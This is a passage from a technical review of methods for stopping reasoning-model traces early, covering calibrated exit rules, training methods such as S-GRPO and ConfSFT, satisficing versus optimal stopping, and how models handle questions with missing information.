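On MATH-500, HiddenStop did no better than a static budget, and it did clearly worse on MMLU-Pro. Its AUC on the training questions was only 0.69 and 0.73. Using other layers or adding position features raised the savings a little, but never above those of LearnStop on MATH-500 or the static budget on MMLU-Pro.

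This result is weaker than the exit tests of Zhang and colleagues and of Boppana and colleagues would suggest, perhaps partly because of where the probe is applied. HiddenStop's checkpoints fall at arbitrary tokens, where Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes also did poorly. Zhang and colleagues instead probe the end of a passage containing an answer, and LYNX probes at a word that tends to mark a change of direction.

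Conformal Thinking offers some support for this explanation. Its calibration procedure selects among several signals, and for Qwen3-8B it consistently selected a probe, which read hidden states at paragraph breaks, over confidence and entropy. The probe was trained on AIME problems, so its success may not carry over to other subjects. Akgül and colleagues compared LYNX only with other early-exit methods, so a comparison with a certified static budget would be informative.

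### Paying for trial answers

The savings described so far are possible only if the software can generate a trial answer from a copy of the model's stored computation and then resume the trace. The only extra tokens to process are then those of the trial answer itself. An operator who uses a model through an API may have to resend the whole trace for each trial answer, and again to resume the trace.

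Suppose a rule checks at 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens and stops at the last of these. Getting the trial answers requires sending 2,048 reasoning tokens as input, and resuming after each of the first five checks requires sending another 1,280 in total. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, this adds the equivalent of 832 output tokens to the 768 already written. The total is well above the cost of the full trace about Allen's age.

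The next table shows the effect on Qwen3-32B's savings on GSM8K. The last column gives the result of using the calibration questions to choose among static budgets and versions of LearnStop with 2, 4, 7 or 14 checkpoints.

| Price of a re-sent input token, relative to an output token | Static budget | LearnStop, 14 checkpoints | Chosen by calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
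| 0.025 | 32.6% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| 0.25 | 23.6% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

At the highest overhead per trial answer, every LearnStop threshold that passed the test used at least as much compute as full reasoning. HiddenStop takes only one trial answer per question, so the overhead reduces its savings less. At the same overhead, it saved 9.5% on MATH-500, compared with 7.1% for the static budget and nothing for LearnStop.

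Re-sending the trace has much less effect on time, because a model processes existing text far faster than it generates new text. When Dong and colleagues served Qwen3-8B on their own hardware, mean response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated. Switching off the stored computation raised LearnStop's time per token by at most 4%, so DEER's slow responses in Xiang and colleagues' tests probably had other causes. The static budget shortened the slowest responses the most. On MMLU-Pro, one response in ten took longer than 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 seconds with LearnStop and 48 seconds with the static budget.

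A rule can also learn when a trial answer is worth requesting. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, built a system for multiple-choice questions on Qwen3.5-4B, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It makes three decisions:

- A trained gate estimates the chance that reasoning would correct the model's immediate answer, subtracts the chance that it would spoil it, and starts the reasoning only if the difference is large enough.
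- During the reasoning, a trained trigger reads hidden states at the ends of sentences and requests a trial answer when a confident, correct one seems likely.
- An entropy threshold decides whether to accept that answer.

On 768 questions, the system reached 84.4% accuracy with an average of 525 output tokens. Capping every trace at 512 tokens gave 77.1% with about the same number of tokens. A cap of 1,024 gave 85.5%, slightly higher than the learned system, but took 9.4 seconds per question instead of 5.1.

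Part of the advantage over the shorter cap comes from the gate, which skips reasoning on some questions and leaves more for the rest. The benefit of the learned trigger is less clear. With the same gate, the trigger requested fewer trial answers than a rule that checked at regular intervals, but responses took longer, presumably because it detected finished answers later.

### Moving a rule to new questions

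The certification holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by calibrating rules on one benchmark and using them unchanged on another with the same model, in 44 pairings. The static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18 pairings. In the worst cases, the static budget lost 50.8% of all questions and LearnStop lost 45.0%.

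Nearly all of these failures came from moving a rule from a task with short traces to one with longer traces. When calibrated on GSM8K and applied to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the static budget lost 22.6% of questions and LearnStop lost 21.6%. LearnStop did about as badly as the fixed cap even though its features respond to each question. Rules moved in the opposite direction were usually safe but too cautious. Static budgets moved to tasks with shorter traces saved 6.7% on average, compared with 24.3% for budgets calibrated on those tasks.

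Repeating the calibration on questions from the new benchmark brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 pairings, even when LearnStop kept its old classifier. It is hard to tell when recalibration is needed, because a wrong answer caused by stopping early looks like any other answer, and the model never writes the correct one it would have reached. To check, an operator has to let the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers and count how many correct answers the exit rule would have lost.

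This also limits LYNX's guarantee, since Akgül and colleagues set its thresholds on MATH and reused them everywhere. At $c = 0.95$, QwQ-32B lost 7.5 points of accuracy on AMC 2023 (three problems out of 40) and 6.7 on AIME 2024 (two out of 30). With so few problems, these drops cast doubt on the guarantee for those benchmarks but don't show that it fails.

### Giving up on a question

LearnStop saves tokens on questions the model can't solve, but it returns a wrong answer without indicating that it gave up. Conformal Thinking makes giving up a separate decision, with an upper threshold at which the model stops because it is confident and a lower one at which it abandons the question. CoDE-Stop also has two exits, but Conformal Thinking sets its thresholds from a risk limit for each kind of mistake.

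The lower threshold rises during the trace, so the model has to become more confident in order to continue. After $\omega$ tokens, with a maximum of $B$, the threshold is

$$\lambda(\omega) = l + \frac{u - l}{1 + e^{-k(\omega - sB)}}$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the threshold's lowest and highest possible values, $s$ sets when it reaches the midpoint between them, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. For example, if $l = 0$, $u = 0.9$, $s = 0.5$, $k = 0.001$ and $B = 10{,}000$, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.5 would end after about 5,200 tokens.

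Each threshold has its own measure of harm. For the upper one, Wang and colleagues count every confident exit with a wrong answer, including those where the full trace would also have been wrong. Lost-correct risk excludes those cases. For the lower one, the harm is the share of trial answers at the current and later checkpoints that are correct. If the model gives up at the sixth of ten checkpoints, and the trial answers from the sixth onward would have been wrong, wrong, right, right and right, the harm is 0.6.

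Wang and colleagues calibrate the upper threshold first and then the lower one, which they acknowledge is less rigorous than calibrating both together. The lower threshold removes some traces before they reach the upper one, which can change the upper threshold's error rate.

They tested the rule on Qwen3-8B with mixtures of AIME and GPQA questions that the model could and couldn't solve with its full budget. When three quarters of the questions were solvable, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, many traces never reached the upper threshold, so with that threshold alone they ran to the maximum length. Adding the lower threshold in those cases cut tokens at similar accuracy.

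As in Dong and colleagues' transfers, moving from short traces to long ones caused problems, mostly for the lower threshold. That threshold's schedule depends directly on trace length, so fitting it to short traces makes the model give up too soon on long ones.

### The best achievable trade-off

Comparing a stopping rule with a fixed budget shows whether the rule is worth having, but not how much a better one could save. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the upper limit on savings and built a benchmark, OTBench, to measure methods against it. They collected 16 traces for each of 963 questions from six models, cut each trace about every 256 tokens, and generated 16 answers from every cut.

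With the answer key, they then calculated the best possible choice of stopping points for any average number of tokens. If action $a$ for case $i$ has accuracy $r_i(a)$ and uses $c_i(a)$ tokens, the best accuracy for an average budget $B$ is

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i(a_i) \le B$$

They solved this for three kinds of choice. Full reasoning had an average accuracy of 72.3%.

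| What can be chosen | Share of full thinking tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
| A separate cap for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| A separate stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | about 81% |

Each kind of choice includes the one above it, so the order of the rows follows from the definitions and the finding is the size of the gaps. Much of the potential saving comes from treating traces of the same question differently, which neither a cap nor a difficulty estimate made in advance can do. The cap in the second row varies from question to question, so it isn't a static budget.

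A real stopping rule is unlikely to reach 14.2%, because the calculation uses the correct answers and can therefore assign no thinking to questions the model never gets right. It also benefits from luck, since it counts a cut as a good place to stop if the model happened to do well on its 16 answers there. The same luck inflates a related measurement, the accuracy that models lose between the best cut in a trace and its end. This loss was 11.1 points with four answers per cut and 9.0 with 16, and more answers would probably lower it further.

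Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of the corresponding limit. ThinkBrake, the method that stops during the trace, compares token probabilities and involves no training, so OTBench has not yet shown how close trained rules such as LearnStop and LYNX come to the limit. OTBench also counts only thinking tokens, so it understates what an operator would pay to use a rule that depends on frequent trial answers.

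## Training models to stop sooner by themselves

Stopping rules leave the model unchanged, so an operator has to run them on every question. Training can instead make the model write shorter traces under ordinary sampling, with no need for trial answers. But a lower token count doesn't show what the model has learned. It may have learned to stop once its answer settles, or to reach the same answer in fewer words. It may also have dropped checks that it sometimes needed.

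### What a reward for the answer leaves out

Suppose a model answers a question four times. Two outputs are correct, with traces of 500 and 950 tokens, and two are wrong. If the reward depends only on the answer, DeepSeek's formula for comparing outputs gives both correct ones the same score. The last two columns of the next table include a length term, which subtracts 0.2 from a correct output's reward for every 1,000 tokens.

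| Output | Reward for answer | Score | Reward with length term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | +1.00 | 0.90 | +1.10 |
| Correct, 950 tokens | 1 | +1.00 | 0.81 | +0.89 |
| Wrong (two outputs) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

Correctness still affects the score far more than length does, except on easy questions where every output is correct. If the group contains only the two correct outputs, the reward for the answer gives both a score of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. With the length term, their scores become +1 and −1, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the gap of 0.09. The longer correct output then gets the score that a wrong answer had before.

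DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In *S-GRPO*, Dai, Yang and Si (2025) applied it to four models, rewarding correct answers regardless of length. The change in average output length ranged from −1.7% to +18.9%.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO without a length term shortened outputs by 11% to 30%, depending on the model. They attribute this to the token limit in training, which allowed about 8,000 tokens per output, compared with 32,768 in their tests. Shorter outputs are less likely to be cut off by such a limit.

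In *Step-GRPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO under two token limits. With a limit of 16,384, the model used 10% fewer tokens and its average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 80.9%. With a limit of 8,192, it used 30% fewer, but accuracy fell to 75.5%. A token limit during training therefore acts as a crude length penalty.

### Rewarding the earliest correct exit

S-GRPO, the method that Dai and colleagues propose, compares different exits from a single trace. The model first writes the trace in full. Software cuts copies of it at eight random points, adds a sentence about limited time and the end-of-thinking token, and lets the model answer. Going through the answers in order of position, each correct one earns half as much as the correct one before it:

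$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1/2^{N_i-1} & \text{if answer } i \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of correct answers up to and including answer $i$. The score is this reward minus the group's average, without the division by the standard deviation.

Suppose the trace about Allen's age were cut at the seven points tested earlier. The wrong answers at 0 to 384 tokens would get a reward of 0, and the correct ones at 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens would get 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The full trace would get 0.125. Subtracting the average of these eight rewards, 0.23, gives the exit at 512 tokens a score of +0.77 and the full trace a score of −0.11, even though the full trace's answer is also correct.

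The largest reward goes to the first correct answer, even if the model guessed it or would later change it. In the pie-chart trace, stopping at token 1,235 would have earned the full reward, although the model went on to change that answer.

The next table gives average accuracy and output tokens on five benchmarks. The length penalty is an older method that lowers the reward for correct outputs that are longer than average.

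| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with length penalty | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.0%, 9,147 | 76.0%, 9,248 | 74.5%, 3,700 | 76.1%, 3,556 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 80.4%, 5,727 | 79.2%, 6,809 | 77.2%, 3,699 | 81.1%, 3,253 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9%, 8,293 | 82.3%, 8,150 | 82.6%, 4,914 | 84.3%, 4,922 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4%, 7,251 | 85.5%, 7,521 | 84.5%, 4,604 | 85.8%, 4,322 |

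By these counts, S-GRPO saved 40% to 61% of the tokens. The abstract gives 35.4% as the smallest saving, but the counts for that model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, show a saving of 43%. The largest gain in accuracy was 6.1 points, for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but little of it came from early exits, since plain GRPO gained 6.0. The ordinary length penalty saved nearly as many tokens as S-GRPO in most cases, so S-GRPO's main advantage over it is accuracy, which was 1.3 to 3.8 points higher.

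Without the halving, when every correct exit earned the same reward, Qwen3-8B's outputs averaged 8,179 tokens, almost as many as before training. When only the shortest correct exit earned a reward, they averaged 4,390 tokens, but accuracy was 81.7% instead of 84.3%. On AIME 2024, it was 69.6% instead of 77.3%.

In one GSM8K example, Dai and colleagues cut the untrained model's trace to the length that the S-GRPO model had used, and the answer was wrong. So the trained model had reached the solution by a shorter route, rather than just stopping earlier on the same one. It was also more accurate than the untrained model when both had a tight token limit. Both results suggest that S-GRPO helps the model reach the solution sooner, which is useful but isn't the same as recognising when to stop.

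### Counting steps instead of tokens

Chen and colleagues argue that a penalty on tokens can't distinguish redundant text from necessary reasoning. Their method, Step-GRPO, counts steps. The number of steps $k_i$ is one more than the number of times output $i$ contains "Wait", "Alternatively" or a similar word, and $\mu$ is the average for the correct outputs in the group. The reward is

$$R_i = \alpha\, C_i\left[1 - \beta\tanh\left(\frac{k_i-\mu}{\mu}\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)F_i,$$

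where $C_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $F_i$ rewards the right format, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If two correct outputs have two and six steps, $\mu$ is 4 and the brackets come to 1.23 and 0.77. The bracket never falls below 0.5, so with equal formatting a correct output always earns more than a wrong one. During training, software also ends traces early when a trial answer is confident enough, much as DEER does, so that the model learns from short outputs.

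On Qwen3-8B, Step-GRPO used 32% fewer tokens and raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.1%. The gain came mostly from six more correct answers on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. On GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions differ from the mathematics used in training, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.1%.

That loss may not be real. The scores seem to come from one attempt per question, and Dai and colleagues measured only 55.6% for the same untrained model when they averaged eight attempts. In Chen and colleagues' test, plain GRPO also scored lower than the untrained model, at 54.6%, so shorter traces aren't clearly the cause.

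A more basic concern is that the reward counts particular words. Scalena and colleagues found that these words appear about as often before the answer settles as after, so they don't identify redundant text. A model could also lower its count by rephrasing. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o sort the steps of 200 traces into forward reasoning, checking and redundancy. Under Step-GRPO, 10.9% of steps were redundant, the lowest share of the models compared. Checks made up 22.9% of steps, against 21.7% for a method that penalises tokens. That difference is too small to show that counting steps protects useful checks, and a similar share of a shorter trace means fewer checks.

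### Learning from short traces

A model can also learn by imitating short, correct traces. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on traces that DEER had shortened, and its average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 72.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell to 47.0% and outputs grew by 22%. The model had apparently learned to imitate short mathematics traces without learning when to stop on science questions.

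Huang and colleagues used short traces in reinforcement learning instead. For each question, their method, SAGE-RL, takes two outputs from the SAGE search and six from ordinary sampling. The reward depends on the answer and has no length term, so short traces gain an advantage mainly by leading to correct answers more often.

Suppose both search outputs and three of the six ordinary ones are correct. Each correct output then scores +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The search outputs average +0.77 and the ordinary ones −0.26, so training moves the model toward the search outputs, which tend to be short. If all eight are correct, every score is zero and the question doesn't train the model toward shorter or longer outputs.

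On their project page, Huang and colleagues report 2.1% higher average accuracy and 44.1% fewer tokens on six mathematics benchmarks, "compared to state-of-the-art baselines". In their detailed results, those figures instead match a comparison of three of the four trained models with the same models before training. The fourth, DeepScaleR, is a version of the 1.5B model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. The next table shows all four, with averages calculated from the six benchmarks.

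| Model | GRPO: tokens, accuracy | SAGE-RL with GRPO: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −28%, +2.5 points | −40%, +4.1 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −26%, +1.3 points | −46%, +2.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −30%, −0.8 points | −47%, +0.2 points |
| DeepScaleR | −11%, +2.5 points | −18%, +3.2 points |

Plain GRPO with its token limit saved 28% on average for the first three models, so the search traces account for about 16 of the 44 percentage points. The traces added little to the training time, which rose from 27.1 to 30.2 hours for the smallest model.

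SAGE-RL also made models more likely to stop at their first correct step. Before training, more than 80% of samples on MATH-500 continued past that step, and it came on average about 60% of the way through the reasoning. Huang and colleagues report that after training, the share of samples that continued fell substantially, and the first correct step came markedly closer to the end on average.

The higher ratio is good evidence that training moved the stopping point itself. If every part of a trace shrank by 40%, a correct answer at token 500 of 952 would move to token 300 of 571, and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio rises only if the text after the answer shrinks by a larger percentage than the text before it.

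But a model that always stopped at its first answer, right or wrong, would also have a high ratio. The measure covers only correct outputs, so it can't show whether the model judges its answer before stopping. Researchers could test this by counting how often the trained model still corrects a wrong first answer.

### Which questions shrink most

A model that could detect when it had reasoned enough should save the largest share of tokens on easy questions, where the answer usually stops changing earlier in the trace. Three of the studies trained Qwen3-8B, so their results can be roughly compared. The last column shows results for a length penalty on tokens, which Chen and colleagues used as a baseline.

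| Benchmark | S-GRPO | SAGE-RL with GRPO | Step-GRPO | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45% saved | – | 43% saved | 66% saved |
| MATH-500 | 43% saved | 47% saved | 34% saved | 56% saved |
| AIME 2024 | 43% saved | 44% saved | 27% saved | 38% saved |

S-GRPO and SAGE-RL shortened outputs by nearly the same proportion on easy and hard problems. Step-GRPO shortened them more on easy problems, but so did the plain length penalty, which doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sufficient and which lowered average accuracy to 78.4%. The rewards alone can produce this difference, because nearly all outputs on easy problems are correct, so which ones score well depends on length, while on hard problems it depends on correctness.

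Accuracy on harder and unfamiliar questions is more informative. On MATH-500, SAGE-RL and plain GRPO brought the 1.5B model to similar accuracy at the three easiest levels, but at the two hardest, the model trained with SAGE-RL was more accurate and wrote less. With Qwen3-8B, however, SAGE-RL lost 1.2 points on OlympiadBench. S-GRPO trained only on mathematics, but its effect carried over to the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where all four models used 40% to 76% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

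### Training confidence alone

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* describes a method, ConfSFT, that rewards neither short traces nor correct answers. It trains the model to predict its own confidence:

1. The model writes a trace for an old AIME problem.
2. At up to 32 occurrences of "Wait", software takes a trial answer and calculates its confidence as DEER does.
3. Software copies the trace up to that point and adds a sentence that ends "my confidence in the answer so far is".
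4. Training makes the calculated percentage more probable as the next text.

If $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ the trace so far, $p$ the added sentence and $\ell_t$ the percentage, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\ell_t \mid x, y_{<t}, p).$$

The method rounds the confidence up to the next even percentage, so 0.881 becomes a target of "90%". Only the tokens of that percentage count toward the loss, so the model isn't trained on writing the trace or ending it. The method needs no answer key. After training, the model reasons without a confidence prompt or stopping rule, and it doesn't write percentages into its traces.

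ConfSFT still shortened the traces. On five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, it saved 19% of the tokens for Qwen3-4B and 10% to 11% for Nemotron-Nano-8B, gemma-4-E2B and gpt-oss-20b. The abstract's figure of up to 25% comes from Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The researchers kept gpt-oss-20b's reasoning-effort setting at medium in both training and testing, so its saving didn't come from a lower setting.

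Average accuracy changed by −0.7 to +1.1 points. Three of the 20 individual results fell by more than their 95% margins, although the paper describes the changes in accuracy as not statistically significant. By chance alone, about one of the 20 would rise or fall by more than its margin. The three drops were 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 for gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 1.8 for gemma-4-E2B on GPQA-Diamond.

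The paper calls these savings comparable to those of methods that train for brevity. But the length penalty it tested saved only 5.5% on Nemotron and 1.8% on gemma, while the same penalty saved 35% to 60% on the four models that Dai and colleagues trained. ConfSFT looks less effective than a well-tuned length reward, though it needed only about 600 problems, compared with 10,000 for the paper's length penalty.

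To test whether confidence was responsible, the researchers kept the procedure but changed the number the model had to predict. The table gives the change in token count on AIME 2024.

| What the model learned to predict | gemma-4-E2B | Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer was correct | +5.9% | −2.9% |
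| Confidence values in shuffled order | −0.1% | +4.0% |

The result with shuffled values shows that extra training on unfinished traces isn't enough. The result for correctness is more surprising, because learning to recognise right answers should help a model most in stopping early. This may be because confidence mainly reflects whether the answer has settled. In Nemotron's traces, confidence was more closely related to whether the trial answer matched the final one than to whether the trial answer was correct. A yes-or-no label also carries less information than a percentage, which may make it harder to learn from so few problems.

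Predicting confidence may shorten traces because the same hidden states produce both the confidence percentage and the next token. Training may make information about confidence easier for the late layers to use when they score the end-of-thinking token, but this is still a conjecture. Nemotron originally wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95, so it had room to stop sooner. As training went on, its predictions improved and its traces got shorter, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Measuring the end-of-thinking token's score before and after training would be a more direct test.

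Another result counts against the idea that the model simply stops sooner. A classifier sorted the sentences of AIME 2025 traces into eight activities, such as planning, exploring and checking. ConfSFT barely changed the share of each, while several methods that train for brevity changed them much more. It is reassuring that checking kept about the same share. But the text after an answer settles probably contains a larger share of checking than the text before it, so cutting mainly that text should have reduced the overall share of checking. The steady shares therefore suggest that the whole trace shrank. Trial answers from the trained models could test this, because the share of tokens after the answer settles should fall only if the models stop closer to that point.

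## What standard of "good enough" the evidence supports

Training can change when a model stops reasoning, but a shorter trace doesn't show what standard of "good enough", if any, the model applies. Research on human decisions offers two well-defined standards, which can lead to opposite choices.

### Satisficing and optimal stopping

The economist Herbert Simon explained the first standard, *satisficing*, in his 1978 Nobel lecture. A person who satisfices sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that meets it, as when a homeowner accepts the first offer above a set price. Under *optimal stopping*, the person keeps searching only while the expected gain from searching further is worth the resources it would take.

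For a reasoning trace, satisficing could mean stopping as soon as confidence in the current answer reaches a certain level. For optimal stopping, let a correct answer be worth 1, and let $p_t$ be the probability that stopping after $t$ tokens gives a correct answer. The simplest version looks only one step ahead, as in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which compares people with reasoning models. It continues for another $k$ tokens only if

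$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+k}] - p_t > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of those tokens on the same scale. Two invented cases show how this differs from a threshold:

| Confidence now | Expected after 1,000 more tokens | Cost of those tokens | Threshold of 0.95 | Cost-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.03 | continue | stop |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.03 | continue | give up |

In the first case, the cost-based rule stops because the gain of 0.02 is less than the cost of 0.03. In the second, the threshold rule never stops if confidence stays at 0.40, so Conformal Thinking adds a separate threshold for giving up.

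Looking only one step ahead can also make a model stop too soon. Suppose the next 1,000 tokens would not raise its confidence, but the next 3,000 would raise it from 0.40 to 0.80. The penalty for those 3,000 tokens would be 0.09 and the gain 0.40, so continuing is worthwhile. A full optimal-stopping rule accounts for every later stopping point, which matters for reasoning models because their confidence often jumps rather than rising steadily.

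Simon preferred satisficing as an account of human choice because optimal stopping requires estimates of future gains that people often can't make. He noted that aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. He thought these adjustments might eventually lead to the same choices as optimal stopping. A model's stopping points could therefore look nearly optimal even if the model never estimates the value of further thought.

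### Four hypotheses

Each of the following standards could determine when a model ends its own trace, and each implies a prediction that helps distinguish it from the others.

| What governs the stop | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A confidence threshold | The trace ends soon after confidence reaches a certain level, whether the answer is right or wrong. |
| The value of further thought | The trace is short when thinking can't help, and longer when a correct answer is worth more. |
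| Agreement between a stated and a computed answer | The trace ends after a statement that matches the computed answer, and continues if the two differ or nothing is stated. |
| Learned habits of length and format | Training on different examples moves the stop, even where confidence and the value of further thought stay the same. |

The first hypothesis is satisficing and the second is optimal stopping. Agreement is also a kind of satisficing, but the answer has to pass a pass-or-fail test rather than reach a certain level. Stopping out of habit requires no standard, although a habit learned from good examples might end most traces at sensible points.

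### Does confidence end the trace?

If models stopped thinking when their confidence reached a threshold, traces should end soon after that point. In the Nemotron traces from the ConfSFT study, a median of 1,766 tokens came after confidence first reached 0.95. The threshold might be higher than 0.95, but then confidence should still be rising near the end of the trace. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's confidence often jumped to about its final level with at least a third of the trace left.

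Min and colleagues found a similar surplus using trial answers. Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one, although the trial answer may have changed again before the model finished.

Longer traces can be less accurate than shorter ones even if a model always stops at the right moment, because the model stops early when it solves a problem quickly, and when it gets stuck it continues and is more likely to fail. This weakens Huang and colleagues' argument that longer traces would be more accurate if models stopped at the right moment. As evidence that models don't, they cite a study of AIME 2025 problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, in which the longer response was more likely to be wrong on 72% of the problems.

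A confidence threshold would also be an unreliable standard, because confidence can rise without the answer improving. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) measured this in a *looped model*, which passes its hidden states through the same 24 layers up to eight times and writes no reasoning. The study recorded the probability of each answer option after every loop.

Average confidence in right answers was 0.769 after the first loop and 0.869 after the eighth. For wrong answers it went up by nearly as much, from 0.567 to 0.660. These averages don't cover the same questions throughout, since some answers changed from wrong to right or the reverse. The later loops give clearer evidence because 90% of answers were final after the fourth. Accuracy then rose by only another 0.4 points, but confidence kept rising. The calibration error grew from 0.082 at the third loop to 0.093 at the eighth, when about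 one wrong answer in five had a confidence of at least 0.9.

Written reasoning may have the same problem. Xiang and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models were overconfident, especially in wrong answers, and became more overconfident the longer they reasoned. A model set to stop at high confidence might therefore reach that level just by reasoning longer, even if its answer is wrong.

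The looped model also has a trained stopping component, an exit gate. The gate produces an exit probability after each loop, and the model stops when the running total passes one half. With the gate, the model used 4.5 loops on average and was as accurate as with all eight. A confidence threshold did no better than running the same number of loops on every question. So a network can learn a useful stopping signal that differs from confidence in the answer, though ordinary reasoning models lack such a gate.

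### Questions that have no answer

Questions with missing information are a good test of whether models stop when more reasoning can't help. No amount of reasoning can determine $\ln(a+b)$ if the question doesn't give $a$ and $b$. A model that stops when more reasoning isn't worth the extra tokens should decline to answer soon after detecting that the values are missing.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested this by removing a necessary number from GSM8K problems. The table compares response lengths on the original and altered problems. The last column shows how often the model pointed out the gap in an altered problem and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

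| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, number removed | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

DeepSeek-R1's traces on the altered problems averaged 54 steps. Of these traces, 95.5% contained doubt about whether the problem was solvable, which appeared by the second step on average. But the model declined to answer or asked for clarification in only 16.5% of cases.

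This counts against the value hypothesis, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training may offer a defence. It rewarded correct answers, and if every training problem had one, a refusal never earned that reward. Guessing what the user meant could then seem worthwhile. The traces partly fit this reading, since words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" rose from about 4 per response to 45.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) weakened that defence in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They told models to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave that answer on only 21% of unanswerable problems, and it wrote more on them than on answerable ones. In some traces, a model kept rephrasing the problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit, even after stating that information was missing.

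Stopping this model sooner produced more correct refusals:

| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Refused, unanswerable | Tokens, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 21.1% | 4,878 | 69.7% |
| DEER | 28.9% | 3,747 | 63.7% |
| Dynasor | 56.3% | 1,869 | 62.7% |

On the unanswerable problems, the later part of the trace made the model's responses worse on average, so a rule that accurately estimated the value of further thought would have stopped the model sooner. The model might still decide when to stop by estimating that value, but estimate it very poorly. This hypothesis is hard to refute because some estimate can justify almost any trace length.

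Liu and colleagues also took trial answers from the traces that hit the limit. In more than half of those traces, at least one trial answer was a correct "I don't know". Since each trace offered many chances to give that answer, they also asked the model to explain what was wrong with the problem, and it often could. But they told the model in that prompt that the problem was unanswerable, so its explanations don't show that it would have found the flaw unaided.

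The model was less confident in "I don't know" in traces that failed to refuse than in traces that refused. The failed traces may have continued because confidence stayed below a threshold, or because no stated answer matched a computed one. These questions are therefore evidence against the value hypothesis, but they don't show which of the other two explanations is correct.

Habit seems to play a part too. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified missing information in 45.3% of traces but declined to answer in only 18.6%. This detection rate is lower than Fan and colleagues found, but they used different questions and counted any expression of doubt as detection.

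Prompting the model to first check for missing information raised refusals to 52.7% and cut the average response from 2,606 tokens to 715. The prompt also asked for short answers, which probably accounts for some of the shortening. Prompting didn't change the model's weights, so the model could already refuse far more often than it normally did.

Gu and colleagues then trained the model to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, using a reward that required it to stop immediately if it judged the question unanswerable. Refusals rose to 88.5%, with an average response of 349 tokens. On answerable questions, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. The result shows that a model can learn to base its stop on a stated judgement, but it provides little evidence of what made the model stop before training.

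Extra computation can help a model detect that a question lacks the evidence needed to answer it. Gan and colleagues' looped model gave a confident answer to 27.1% of such questions after one loop and 17.5% after eight. Its exit gate also let it run slightly longer on them, for 5.0 loops instead of 4.5. Unlike most reasoning models, this one was trained on unanswerable examples to give no option a high probability.

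### Effort and stakes

A model that stops when further thinking is no longer worth its cost should reason for longer when a correct answer is worth more, and for less time when tokens cost more. There is little direct evidence on whether models do this. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models divide a token budget among questions, the points each question is worth have only a weak effect on the split. DeepSeek-R1 likewise did not follow token budgets in its prompt. Both results suggest that instructions about stakes and costs have little influence on when models stop, at least in models without special training to follow them.

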